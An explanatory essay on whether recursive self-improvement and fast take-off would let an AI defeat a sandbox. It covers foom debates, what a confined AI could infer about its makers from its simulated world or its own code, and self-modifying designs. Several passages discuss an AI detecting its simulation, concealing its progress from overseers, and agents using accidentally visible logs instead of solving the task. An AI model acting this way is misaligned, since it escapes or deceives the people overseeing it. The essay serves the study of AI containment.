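# Recursive self-improvement and fast take-off as an argument against relying on AI sandboxes

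## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A sandbox, or box, is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting or learning about anything outside it. The idea comes from ordinary software security. A web browser, for example, runs the code on each page in a sandbox so that a malicious page cannot read the files on a visitor's disk. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use sandboxes for much the same reason. Many AI systems write and run their own programs, and nobody can predict everything they will do. Inside a sandbox, a developer can give a system a task, watch what happens and wipe the machine afterwards.

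Some proposals go further and place the AI in a simulated world, an artificial environment with its own rules of physics. The host world is the real one, including the computer that runs the simulation. An AI that has only experienced the simulated world should know little about the host world, so people could take their time studying even a dangerous system.

Some writers on AI risk think sandboxing fails for the very systems that make it attractive. They are concerned about an optimiser, a system that searches for actions or designs that score highly on some objective, when it starts searching for changes to its own design. The sandbox may well hold the program at first but might fail once the program has redesigned itself.

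### Self-improvement and take-off

Plenty of software changes itself without recursively improving itself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted self-changing software by how deep the change goes. A computer virus that rewrites its code to hide from detection gets no better at anything. A genetic algorithm, which breeds candidate solutions and keeps the best, gets better at its task, but its method of improving stays as the programmers left it. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a system to get better at improving itself. Yampolskiy gave the example of a program that speeds up other programs, which can improve itself and still fall short of RSI. Run on its own code, it might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. In 2015 he knew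 of no working software capable of RSI.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more loosely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he uses RSI to mean any process in which AI helps to build better AI, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the system edits its own files or builds a separate successor. He also includes cases where the gains soon taper off. This broad definition has the advantage of covering things that already happen. AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and it writes code for new AI systems.

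An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by RSI. (Some economists reserve the phrase for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.) "Take-off" is the period in which it would happen. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes it as the passage from some threshold, often "human-level" ability, to a system capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. In a fast take-off, or "foom", the passage takes hours, days or weeks, too quick for people to respond. In a slow take-off it takes years, with visible intermediate systems along the way. The entry's possible causes of a slow take-off include a learning method too demanding for the available hardware and a dependence on real-world feedback, which arrives only as fast as events happen.

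It is not obvious what to time when measuring the speed of take-off. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed timing the economy. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defined take-off as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Even Christiano's slow take-off would therefore include years of growth far above anything the world economy has known, but the four-year doubling would give warning before the one-year doubling. Christiano thought the disagreement over take-off speed was about what happens before powerful AI arrives, and he expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then.

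This yardstick can make gradual progress in AI look sudden. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, another forum post, describes a world in which AI improves gradually but hardly affects the economy until it is close to transforming it, so output jumps suddenly. The word "slow" can also mislead because gradual progress can be fast. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to want to ski down. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, which has AI going from a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becoming significantly superhuman within another year.

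### From Good's machine to "foom"

Good (1965) set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, before any software existed that could test it. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician with Alan Turing's wartime code-breakers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

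The passage leaves out a step. As Ord notes, the process has to repeat, with one system building a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the needed assumption explicit, in a version that Yampolskiy summarises. Increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. If this holds, a slight initial edge leads to superintelligence after enough generations. The mathematician John von Neumann had already described a similar process with a threshold. He thought that machines that build machines produce ever poorer ones below some critical level of complexity, and that above it the process can become explosive.

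Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would design them. Anyone building a barrier against those later machines would have to do so without being able to foresee their designs.

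Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, developed Good's sketch in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). His default case was a single "seed AI", a program designed for self-improvement, which rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. He wanted to work out how to make such a system benevolent, and his view of sandboxes followed from engineering caution. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's revenue might assume half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer who must keep the bridge standing would assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to reason like the engineer. They should plan for a take-off in "weeks or hours", and for the program to change its own architecture without human input or real-world experience. They should also assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI.

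He also ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information. He wrote that such measures might work very well for a while but would fail utterly in the long term. One such measure is a simulation that the AI believes is the only world.

An engineer may design a bridge to hold a full load of trucks without expecting that load. Yudkowsky likewise used very rapid take-off as a safety margin, but he also said plainly that he thought it was the most likely outcome. A reader can accept the scenario as a safety margin while doubting it as a forecast, or the reverse.

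The word "foom" became attached to the scenario in late 2008, during an online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "foom" means ending up far smarter than anything else around. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explains the reasoning by comparison with bonds. If an investor holds a fixed sum in bonds and sets the interest aside, the interest accumulates linearly, $y = mt$, where $m$ is the rate of return and $t$ is time. If the investor spends the interest on more bonds, the holdings grow in proportion to their size, $dy/dt = my$, which gives exponential growth, $y = e^{mt}$. On this picture, human brains are like the fixed sum, because they have produced better and better technology while staying much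 the same themselves. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is like the investor who buys more bonds, because it uses what it produces to improve itself.

Yudkowsky expected that closing that loop would either produce improvements that fail to yield further ones, so that the process quickly dies out, or lead to the rapid acceleration he called "FOOM". Progress at a pace people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he saw no reason to expect. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that $m$ can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't distinguish a fast take-off from a slow one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later reframed the issue as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking.

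### The case against the sandbox

Good does not mention sandboxes in this passage. Drawing a conclusion about containment from an intelligence explosion requires further claims about what a confined program can find out, what resources it has, and what it is trying to do. The full argument has five premises.

1. The AI can learn enough about its situation from its simulated world and its own code. "Enough" might mean recognising that it is a program under observation, or working out something about the machine that runs it.
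2. It can use this knowledge to improve itself with what the sandbox contains, namely the processor, memory and data its builders put there. No new chips or outside experiments arrive to help.
3. The gains compound quickly. Each version finds further improvements, and the climb is over before the people watching have understood it and acted.
4. The AI has reason to do all this, and to look outward. Something in its objective makes greater ability useful to it, and makes the host world worth its attention.
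5. A barrier adequate for the first version is inadequate for the last. The builders tested the sandbox against the program they had, and it now has to hold one they have never met.

The conclusion is that a sandbox fails against a strong system and holds only a weak one, which could have done little damage outside it anyway.

An early statement of this conclusion appears in the discussion of *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post inviting LessWrong's readers to rebuild a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb. EURISKO's author, Douglas Lenat, had never released its source code. Some readers thought the project unwise, because a cruder program that stumbled into self-improvement might be impossible to control. Another suggested building a secure sandbox first. One participant then wrote that "sandboxing adds approximately zero extra defense in those situations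 we would need it", and argued that anyone nervous about such a program should be about as nervous if it ran for ten milliseconds inside thirty nested sandboxes.

That participant gave no significant probability to somebody's spare-time EURISKO improving itself without limit any time soon. The claim was that people should not rely on a sandbox if a program might be on that path. The stronger version, "approximately zero", means that the sandbox does nearly nothing. Elsewhere in the exchange, the participant said only that extra layers might delay the program slightly, stall it completely, or do neither, and that people should therefore not rely on them. This milder version is much easier to defend, and it can be true even if the sandbox works.

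One of two replies in the EURISKO thread was that a sandbox could be provably sealed. Its proponent accepted nearly all of the other side's assumptions, including an AI that could solve any solvable problem at the first attempt and was determined to discover its true surroundings. He proposed a sandbox with no channel for communicating with people. The AI would face a series of increasingly difficult artificial universes, built so that their problems revealed nothing about the physics or evolutionary history of the host world. Between rounds, people would take as long as they liked to review the solutions and would shelve any version that had learned anything about its makers. He thought there were firm limits to what any system, however intelligent, could do with a given amount of information. Another participant compared this to opening a safe with ten billion possible combinations, where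 cleverness doesn't help without some information about the right one, but conceded that a sufficiently clever AI might need very little.

A similar but narrower design appeared elsewhere in the thread. The AI would work only on mathematics and output only proofs, and the operators would reset it after every run and formally verify the software enclosing it. Its author thought that confining untrusted code is easy, and that the hard part is hiding the confinement from the program, which is unnecessary if the system only proves theorems.

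The sceptic objected to the sealed sandbox because people were using human minds to predict what a greater mind could not do. The AI might conceal how much it had worked out, particularly if its makers shut it down whenever it came close. The makers might also grow bored with a system that never seemed to make progress, and stop checking it.

The sceptic had counted ten milliseconds in the smallest meaningful intervals of physical time, which makes it sound alarming. The other reply was that a program does its work in processor cycles, so someone afraid of sudden self-improvement could run the AI on a slow processor.

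The replies address different parts of the argument. A sealed sandbox, if anyone can build one, denies the AI information about the host world and contains it with a barrier that does not weaken as the AI becomes more intelligent. A slow processor changes neither the information nor the barrier, but it gives the people watching the AI more time. Each premise can also fail on its own. A program might learn a great deal about its situation but be unable to get more out of its hardware, or it might improve itself rapidly but have no interest in the host world.

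The claim of "approximately zero extra defense" therefore requires all five conditions to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent. They are not really independent, since a system that had improved itself a great deal would presumably also be better at working out where it was, so the figure only shows how quickly confidence falls when a conclusion depends on several plausible steps. A one-in-three chance of failure would still be enough to support the milder conclusion that one should not rely on the sandbox.

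## What could an AI infer about our world from a simulated one?

Apart from what an AI learns from its own code, the first premise depends on what it can infer from its simulated world. It might infer the physics of the host world, something about the people who built the simulation, or only that a computer is generating everything it sees. How much it can infer depends first on the kind of physics those people chose for the simulation.

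A sandbox might simulate real physics accurately. An AI inside it could run experiments, as human scientists do, and discover our laws of motion, electricity and chemistry. Those laws would also hold outside the sandbox, so the AI would only have to guess that they do.

Alternatively, the builders might invent a toy world in which, say, heavy objects fall more slowly than light ones. An AI could then learn every law of its world and still know nothing about ours. Most existing simulators are somewhere in between. A physics engine for robots or video games usually models everyday mechanics but not atoms, so an AI inside could learn a rough version of Newton's laws but no chemistry.

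An AI could learn our physics from an accurate simulation. The main dispute is over how much a very intelligent system could infer from a small or distorted sample of the world.

### "That Alien Message"

The best-known case for "very far" is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one star per second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the sequence as binary digits. The digits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups, which suggests a picture with 512 cells in each row. The flickering stops after 256 rows. The message is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and takes about seven weeks to arrive.

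Physicists spend the next ten years studying the picture. One of their two leading theories is that it is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. Then a second, slightly different picture arrives, which fits the objects having moved a little in that space. A third, ten years later, shows how the movements change and forces a major revision of the theory. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. Much later they realise that some of the objects are creatures with tentacles, who are trying to teach them the word "rock".

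The humans in the story represent an AI, and the creatures represent its makers. Each picture represents one frame from a camera. The creatures think slowly and are not very intelligent. By the time they start a conversation, the humans have already worked out much of the creatures' psychology, and the humans go on to outwit them.

Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might consider it less likely than Newtonian mechanics. (At least three frames are needed to show acceleration, since two positions give a speed and a third shows whether the speed has changed.) The superintelligence might even arrive at the hypothesis from a single frame of a bent blade of grass.

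Yudkowsky was answering people who say that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. He agreed that there is, since one more bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 500 bits that each halved the possibilities could pick out one from $2^{500}$, and a reader of a later post credited Yudkowsky with the estimate that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down. Half a megabyte is thousands of times more than that. The story makes a good case that the quantity of data is rarely what limits an intelligent observer.

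The story does less to show that the data will be about the right things. One reader objected that the humans in it use their experience of a whole world to solve the puzzle, and that an AI which had only ever seen the pictures would have nothing comparable to draw on. Yudkowsky himself conceded in passing that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation.

### Three frames of an apple

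A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal granted that the superintelligence could decode the image file and learn a good deal from it. From two frames of a slightly rotating apple, it could infer a solid, three-dimensional object, because markings near the centre move further across the picture than those near the edge, while some vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. With a few more frames, it could be confident that the apple falls with constant acceleration.

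After that, an AI would quickly learn less from each additional frame, and the twenty-first would add almost nothing to what it learned from the first twenty.

Observing constant acceleration is also far from enough to infer Newton's law of gravity, according to which all masses attract each other. If the webcam shows two apples falling side by side, they do not visibly approach each other, which seems to count against the law. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move by a little over a nanometre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass, but the correction doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this sort of force in the eighteenth century, but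 he needed an experiment built for the purpose, with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance in a draught-proof enclosure.

Other theories explain the falling apple at least as well as Newton's. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. To prefer Newton's theory, the AI would have to posit an unseen object some $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything on the screen. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because the early evidence favoring it over Newton's theory came from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and from the bending of starlight near the Sun, observed during an eclipse.

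Several readers replied that titotal had misjudged what counts as simple. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same motion for an apple, so the frames cannot favour either, and the AI's preference would depend on which theory it found more natural beforehand. An AI as comfortable with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry might treat Einstein's as the default. titotal answered that general relativity was a natural step for Einstein because he already had special relativity and the laws of electromagnetism, and that an AI with three frames has neither.

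Einstein did get a long way on few observations. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity as a case study of discovery from scarce data, and argues that compressing data cannot account for it. The case supports Yudkowsky on how little data a great theory may need, but Zahavy's argument counts against Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, which is essentially a perfect compressor of data. That reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical idealisation that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight.

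Another reader pointed out that a hypothesis of this kind has to predict the actual pixels, so it needs what the reader called bridge rules, which connect the laws of physics to the observer's data. These rules specify, for example, that there is a camera on a planet with apples. They take far more bits to describe than the laws do, so the shortest total description might combine the wrong laws with shorter bridge rules.

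Yudkowsky's wording is consistent with most of this. An AI that considers all reasonably simple theories would have general relativity on its list before it saw the first frame. But titotal's analysis shows that the frames would barely move it up the list, and to act on its physics, the AI would need to know which theory was true.

titotal then revealed that both of the post's illustrations, an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics. Neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or general relativity, so there was nothing in the pictures' own physics for anyone to find. An AI in a toy world would be in the same position.

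One reader answered this too, pointing out that somebody had made the picture and chosen to show it. An AI could ask what kinds of universe contain beings who make pictures of apples. The reader thought it could in principle reach general relativity this way, though probably not in practice. The evidence would then be the picture's existence and the choices behind it, rather than how the apple moves.

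Readers of Yudkowsky's story had argued over the same idea in 2008. One doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because the video could just as easily have come from any number of alien species. Another listed what the video might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the design of the camera and its makers' three-colour vision. The first reader agreed that this narrowed the possibilities, but thought that creatures who breathe oxygen and see three colours could still have all sorts of minds. That seems right, and it matters for the sandbox because an AI could infer very little from facts about gravity and air about what the people outside believe or intend.

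### Finding the laws of a toy world

An AI would presumably need to understand a toy world before it could infer anything about its makers. In 2022 members of LessWrong tried to decipher a file that supposedly came from aliens. The file recorded a queue of numbers evolving under a simple invented rule. According to *alien message contest solution*, participants recovered the rule in two days, though the organiser had allowed two weeks. The organiser took this as evidence of the power of intelligence, but also thought the puzzle too easy, since the file contained the system's entire history and stored its numbers in a standard computer format. A follow-up, *Challenge*, offered a file from a program of similar length, which its author expected nobody to solve.

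Current AI models find such problems hard, at least when nobody tells them that there is a problem. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put twelve language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes. In fourteen scenes they altered one law of physics. In one scene, two balls rise when they come close to each other. The models could push and throw things and build instruments, but they had no task and no hint that anything was unusual. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra made such a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other eleven models never did. Some models noticed something odd but carried on with their plans. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to find a law and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6 per cent.

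Being told what to look for helps, but some kinds of law remain difficult. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) told models that the laws of their simulated universe might differ from ours and asked for an explanation. The best of the eleven models solved half of the 22 invented worlds, given five attempts at each. The strongest models consistently failed when the explanation involved something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension, and the host world is a hidden cause of everything in a simulation.

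A system can also predict its world well without finding the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions were accurate, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between samples of data.

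*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the set-up. The researchers gave the network continuous coordinates, so that it treated nearby positions as similar, and trained it to tolerate small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it began to represent Newton's forces. The data always contained the law, but whether the network found it depended on assumptions people built in.

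These results all concern skill, and success rates will presumably rise as models improve. But more skill does not help if the observations contain no information about the host world.

### How much the observations can contain

Information theory makes Yudkowsky's concession about zero correlation precise. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let $W$ be the host world and $O$ everything the AI observes. If $H(W)$ is the uncertainty about the host world at the start, and $H(W \mid O)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the observations, then the mutual information is

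$$I(W;O) = H(W) - H(W \mid O).$$

It is zero when the observations would have been equally likely whatever the host world was like.

Suppose the host world influences what the AI sees only through the choices of the simulation's designers, $D$. These include the laws they programmed, the objects they drew and the file formats they used. Influence then runs along a chain from $W$ to $D$ to $O$, and a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

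$$I(W;O) \le I(W;D).$$

The observations cannot contain more information about the host world than the designers' choices do. Reasoning about the observations cannot add any, so the same limit applies to whatever the AI concludes from them, however intelligent it is.

Suppose the AI considers it equally likely that the makers' eyes have one, two, three or four types of colour receptor. Its uncertainty is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the number.

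- If the makers always store pictures with one colour channel per receptor, a single picture gives the AI all 2 bits.
- If they use colour when they have three or four receptors and grey otherwise, a picture gives 1 bit. The AI can narrow four possibilities down to two, but no further.
- If they follow that last rule only three times in four, and do the opposite the rest of the time, the choice of format carries about 0.19 bits. On seeing colour, the AI's confidence that its makers have at least three receptors rises from 50 to 75 per cent.
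- If they use grey regardless, the AI gets nothing.

In each case, a million more pictures in the same format would add nothing, provided that only the format reveals anything about the makers' eyesight. A cleverer AI could not learn more either, since even a modest one can extract everything the format reveals.

The sealed sandbox in the EURISKO discussion is an attempt to make $I(W;D)$ zero by using artificial universes that reveal nothing about the host world. If it succeeded, its proponent would be right that no amount of intelligence could overcome it. But the theorem doesn't establish whether this is possible, and the sandbox could still disappoint in two ways.

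First, it limits what the AI can learn from its observations, but not what the AI might guess correctly without them. If simple laws of physics are more likely than complicated ones, and ours are simple, then an AI could assign some probability to our laws before it had observed anything. It might also work out a great deal of mathematics without data. But it could not check from inside a toy world which guess about our laws was right.

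Second, the inequality holds only if information about our world can reach the AI only through the designers' choices. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2026), found in early runs of its own hidden-rule simulators that AI agents sometimes looked through logs of earlier attempts, left visible by accident, instead of working out the rules from scratch.

### What designers put in without noticing

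Even if there is no other route, $D$ includes choices the designers do not realise they are making. In the alien-message contest, the queue and its rule were invented and contained nothing about Earth, but the number format was a standard one on real computers, and the organiser later regretted using it.

Human senses leave similar traces. As one reader of *Challenge* explained, the usual red, green and blue channels suit human eyes, stereo sound suits a listener with two ears, and most compression methods discard details people would not notice. An AI that had never met a human could in principle learn something about human perception from which details are missing. A simulated world also reflects its designer's taste. Someone asked to invent a world is likely to put balls and boxes in a room, with gravity pointing down. Choosing the world's laws at random would help, but a person would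 still have to write the list of options.

The computer running a simulation also leaves traces, because its memory is finite. It has to round numbers and usually divides space into a grid. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what people would observe if our universe ran on a cubic grid. A grid has preferred directions, along its axes and across its diagonals, whereas in ordinary physics all directions are equivalent. The differences between directions would be greatest at the highest energies.

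The review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes the resulting test. Protons from space lose energy when they collide with radiation left over from the early universe, which should limit the cosmic rays that reach us to about $5 \times 10^{19}$ electronvolts. If our universe were simulated on a grid, that limit would vary across the sky. Beane and colleagues calculated from the observed cut-off in cosmic-ray energies that any such grid must have a spacing below roughly $2 \times 10^{-27}$ metres. No practical simulation of a world for an AI would come near that resolution, so its grid would be much easier to detect.

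It is much easier for an AI to infer that a computer is generating its world than to infer who owns the computer. Rounding and grids are common in simulations, whoever builds them. If, for illustration, such artefacts appeared in 90 per cent of simulated worlds and 1 per cent of others, an AI that found them should multiply its odds of being in a simulation by 90. But if human and alien programmers would leave the same artefacts, finding them wouldn't change the odds that the programmers are human rather than alien.

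The first conclusion is not certain either. A universe could have a grid in its physics, and Beane and colleagues assumed a fairly crude simulation method that better programmers might improve. Still, someone relying on a sandbox should assume that a capable AI could work out that its world is a computation, even if it could learn very little about who was running it.

### Systems that already know

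The discussion so far has assumed an AI that knows only its simulated world, but developers train the leading AI systems of 2026 on enormous amounts of human writing, including physics textbooks, computer manuals and novels. Wiemann and colleagues note that the best models score over 90 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score between 65 and 74 per cent. In terms of the theorem, the training text is a second route from the host world to the AI, and it carries a great deal of information.

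For these systems, the first premise holds for physics, computers and human psychology without any difficult inference. Putting such a model in a toy world might hide which machine it is running on and who is watching, but it cannot remove the model's knowledge that people build simulations and test AI in them.

A few developers train models on restricted text, mostly for historical research or to see what a model can discover for itself. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one whose training text ends in that year, before electronic computers existed. The developers of a similar model with a cut-off of 1900 had to build a separate version for physics experiments because the standard one had some later text in its training data, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Even a perfectly filtered model would have learned a great deal about human psychology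 from the books it was trained on. An AI without that knowledge would have to be trained on something other than human writing, as in Jacob Cannell's proposal to train AI inside simulations that leave out knowledge of the host world.

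## What does a program gain by reading its own code?

However carefully people strip a simulated world of clues about Earth, the AI they put in it is still something they made. In February 2010 a LessWrong reader gave this as the reason for abandoning the idea of a sandboxed AI that knows nothing about humans. Even in a very simple world nothing like ours, the reader wrote, the AI "still has access to it own source code". Without that access, it could still observe its own behaviour and think about it.

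A confined AI might learn something about its programmers from its source code, which bears on the first premise of the argument against sandboxes. It could also edit the code to improve itself, which the second premise depends on.

### Code as evidence about its makers

The 2010 reader saw an AI's code as evidence about the people who wrote it. The program would presumably be huge, and it would contain a lot of information about how intelligent its authors were and how they thought. The reader didn't know how an AI would use this information, but couldn't rule out that it would find a way.

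The limit from the data processing inequality still holds when the AI can read its own code, because the code is one more thing it observes. But writing the code involves further choices by the designers, and these could reveal far more than a few balls in a room. Ordinary source code has English comments and variable names that show what the programmer had in mind. Translating it into machine instructions removes most of that, although the choices of algorithms and number formats remain.

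Someone replied by asking whether the AI would necessarily have access to its code, and compared that assumption to expecting a brain in a vat to work out its own anatomy by introspection. The comparison seems right. People think with neurons, but they needed microscopes and slices of brain tissue to discover them. A program likewise needs some means of reading its own file, and its operators can decline to provide one.

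The reply is weaker against the point about behaviour. An AI might notice that it is quick at arithmetic, or that it forgets things after a certain time. It would learn something about its design from this, but probably not much about its designers.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wanted to remove even this kind of self-knowledge. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), he proposed a system with no concept of itself. Its developers would train it to predict missing pieces of data, such as text from the internet. To look for a cure for cancer, they would ask it for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. If the oracle ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that machine, but it would not conclude that the project was itself. Byrnes thought that a system that did not know it was a physical thing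 could not engage in deception or self-preservation.

One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world helps you predict it, so training a system to predict might produce self-knowledge even if nobody wanted it. Byrnes conceded part of this. He had offered Solomonoff induction as an example of a system without self-knowledge, but he added that it selects a prediction program, and it was not obvious whether that program would have a concept of itself.

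Another commenter doubted that anyone could keep traces of the oracle's own effects out of its data. The commenter had worked for an advertising company whose customer data met the legal standard for anonymity, but the staff later found they could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes answered that he would leave the data alone and stop the system from knowing its own internal states, which he saw as a problem of hardware and software design. He soon replaced the proposal with another, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction either.

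One of Byrnes's observations still holds despite the objections. If people described the oracle's design in the third person and asked how scientists might improve that type of system, the oracle could help to improve its own design, and so take part in RSI, without recognising itself. Hiding an AI's identity from it therefore wouldn't stop it from improving systems like itself if it had the design to work on.

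### How a program can contain its own description

It can seem impossible for a program to contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The solution is to use the same text twice, as in this instruction:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

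Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with an exact copy of it. A program that prints its own source code in this way is a quine. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text between the quotation marks is a template with a gap marked `%r`. The final command fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. This avoids an endless regress because the template contains only a gap where its own text will go.

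The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for much more than printing. Let $f$ be any computable rule that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. Write $\varphi_e$ for what the program with text $e$ does when it runs. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that for every such $f$ there is some $e$ for which

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

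If $f$ turns any text $x$ into a program that prints $x$, then $e$ is a quine. If $f$ turns $x$ into a program that simulates $x$ for a thousand steps, then $e$ simulates itself for a thousand steps.

To prove this, let $d(u)$ be the text of a program that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text, then runs the output as a program. Let $v$ be a program that computes $f(d(u))$ when given $u$. The program we want is $e = d(v)$. Running $e$ means running $v$ on $v$'s own text, which produces $f(d(v)) = f(e)$, and then running the result.

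A program seldom needs this trick in practice, because it can usually open its own file on the disk. But the theorem shows that a program can, in principle, work on a complete copy of itself. The copy isn't necessarily useful, since the quine above has a perfect description of itself but can only print it.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, described in 2003 how a program might use knowledge of its own code. His Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a second part that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it can assume about its environment, and the reward it is supposed to maximise.

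The second part searches for a rewrite of the code together with a proof that making the rewrite now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds both, the machine makes the change. A rewrite can alter any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The comparison with further searching stops the machine from accepting a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one.

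The design is hard to fault in theory, but nobody has made it work on practical problems. Yampolskiy classes it with brute-force methods, which in principle consider every possible program up to some length and choose one that is provably better. There are far too many programs for this to be feasible. Even strings of only 100 eight-bit characters have about $10^{240}$ possibilities, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

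An AI that was very good at mathematics could search far more cleverly than this, but it would still need premises from which to prove that a change was worth making. For a program that sorts lists, "this version gives the same output in fewer steps" is a mathematical statement about the code. But for most AI systems, the value of a change depends on messy details of the system's training and circumstances. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding tools to an AI that writes software. More tools ought to help, but a testing tool designed for one set-up may confuse the AI in another. They conclude that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice.

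There is also a limit in principle, because Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in some specified way. People can still prove things about many individual programs, so the theorem doesn't rule out a Gödel machine that makes some improvements. But it does mean that the machine may never find a proof for a change that would have helped.

### Where a neural network keeps its ability

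The 2010 reader imagined an AI as a huge program, and the Gödel machine also has its abilities written in its code. The abilities of today's leading systems are instead stored in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A few hundred lines of code are enough to define a transformer and run it. Those lines can be exactly the same before training, when the model produces gibberish, and after training, when it answers graduate-level science questions.

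An AI that read this code would learn what kind of network it was. If it also read the training code, it could learn how people had trained it. It might learn something from this about how to build a better system, but very little about why it was good at chemistry or bad at chess. Reading the weights would be a much bigger job. A model with 70 billion weights that could take in a million numbers at once would have to fill its input 70,000 times to see each weight once, and it would then have a list of unlabeled numbers.

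Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat this lack of self-access as a possible barrier to RSI. They start from von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity build ever poorer machines, and propose an equivalent "introspection threshold" for AI. Below this level of self-modelling, a system's attempts to improve itself accumulate errors and stall, so sustained improvement is possible only above it.

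The formal part of the paper uses Kleene's theorem. A program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, $T$, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same. The step limit keeps the evaluation computable, which avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem. The paper proves that a program with this structure can eventually turn itself into any other program. It also proves a converse, that a self-contained program that can direct its own modification in this complete way must contain a description of itself and an interpreter for that description.

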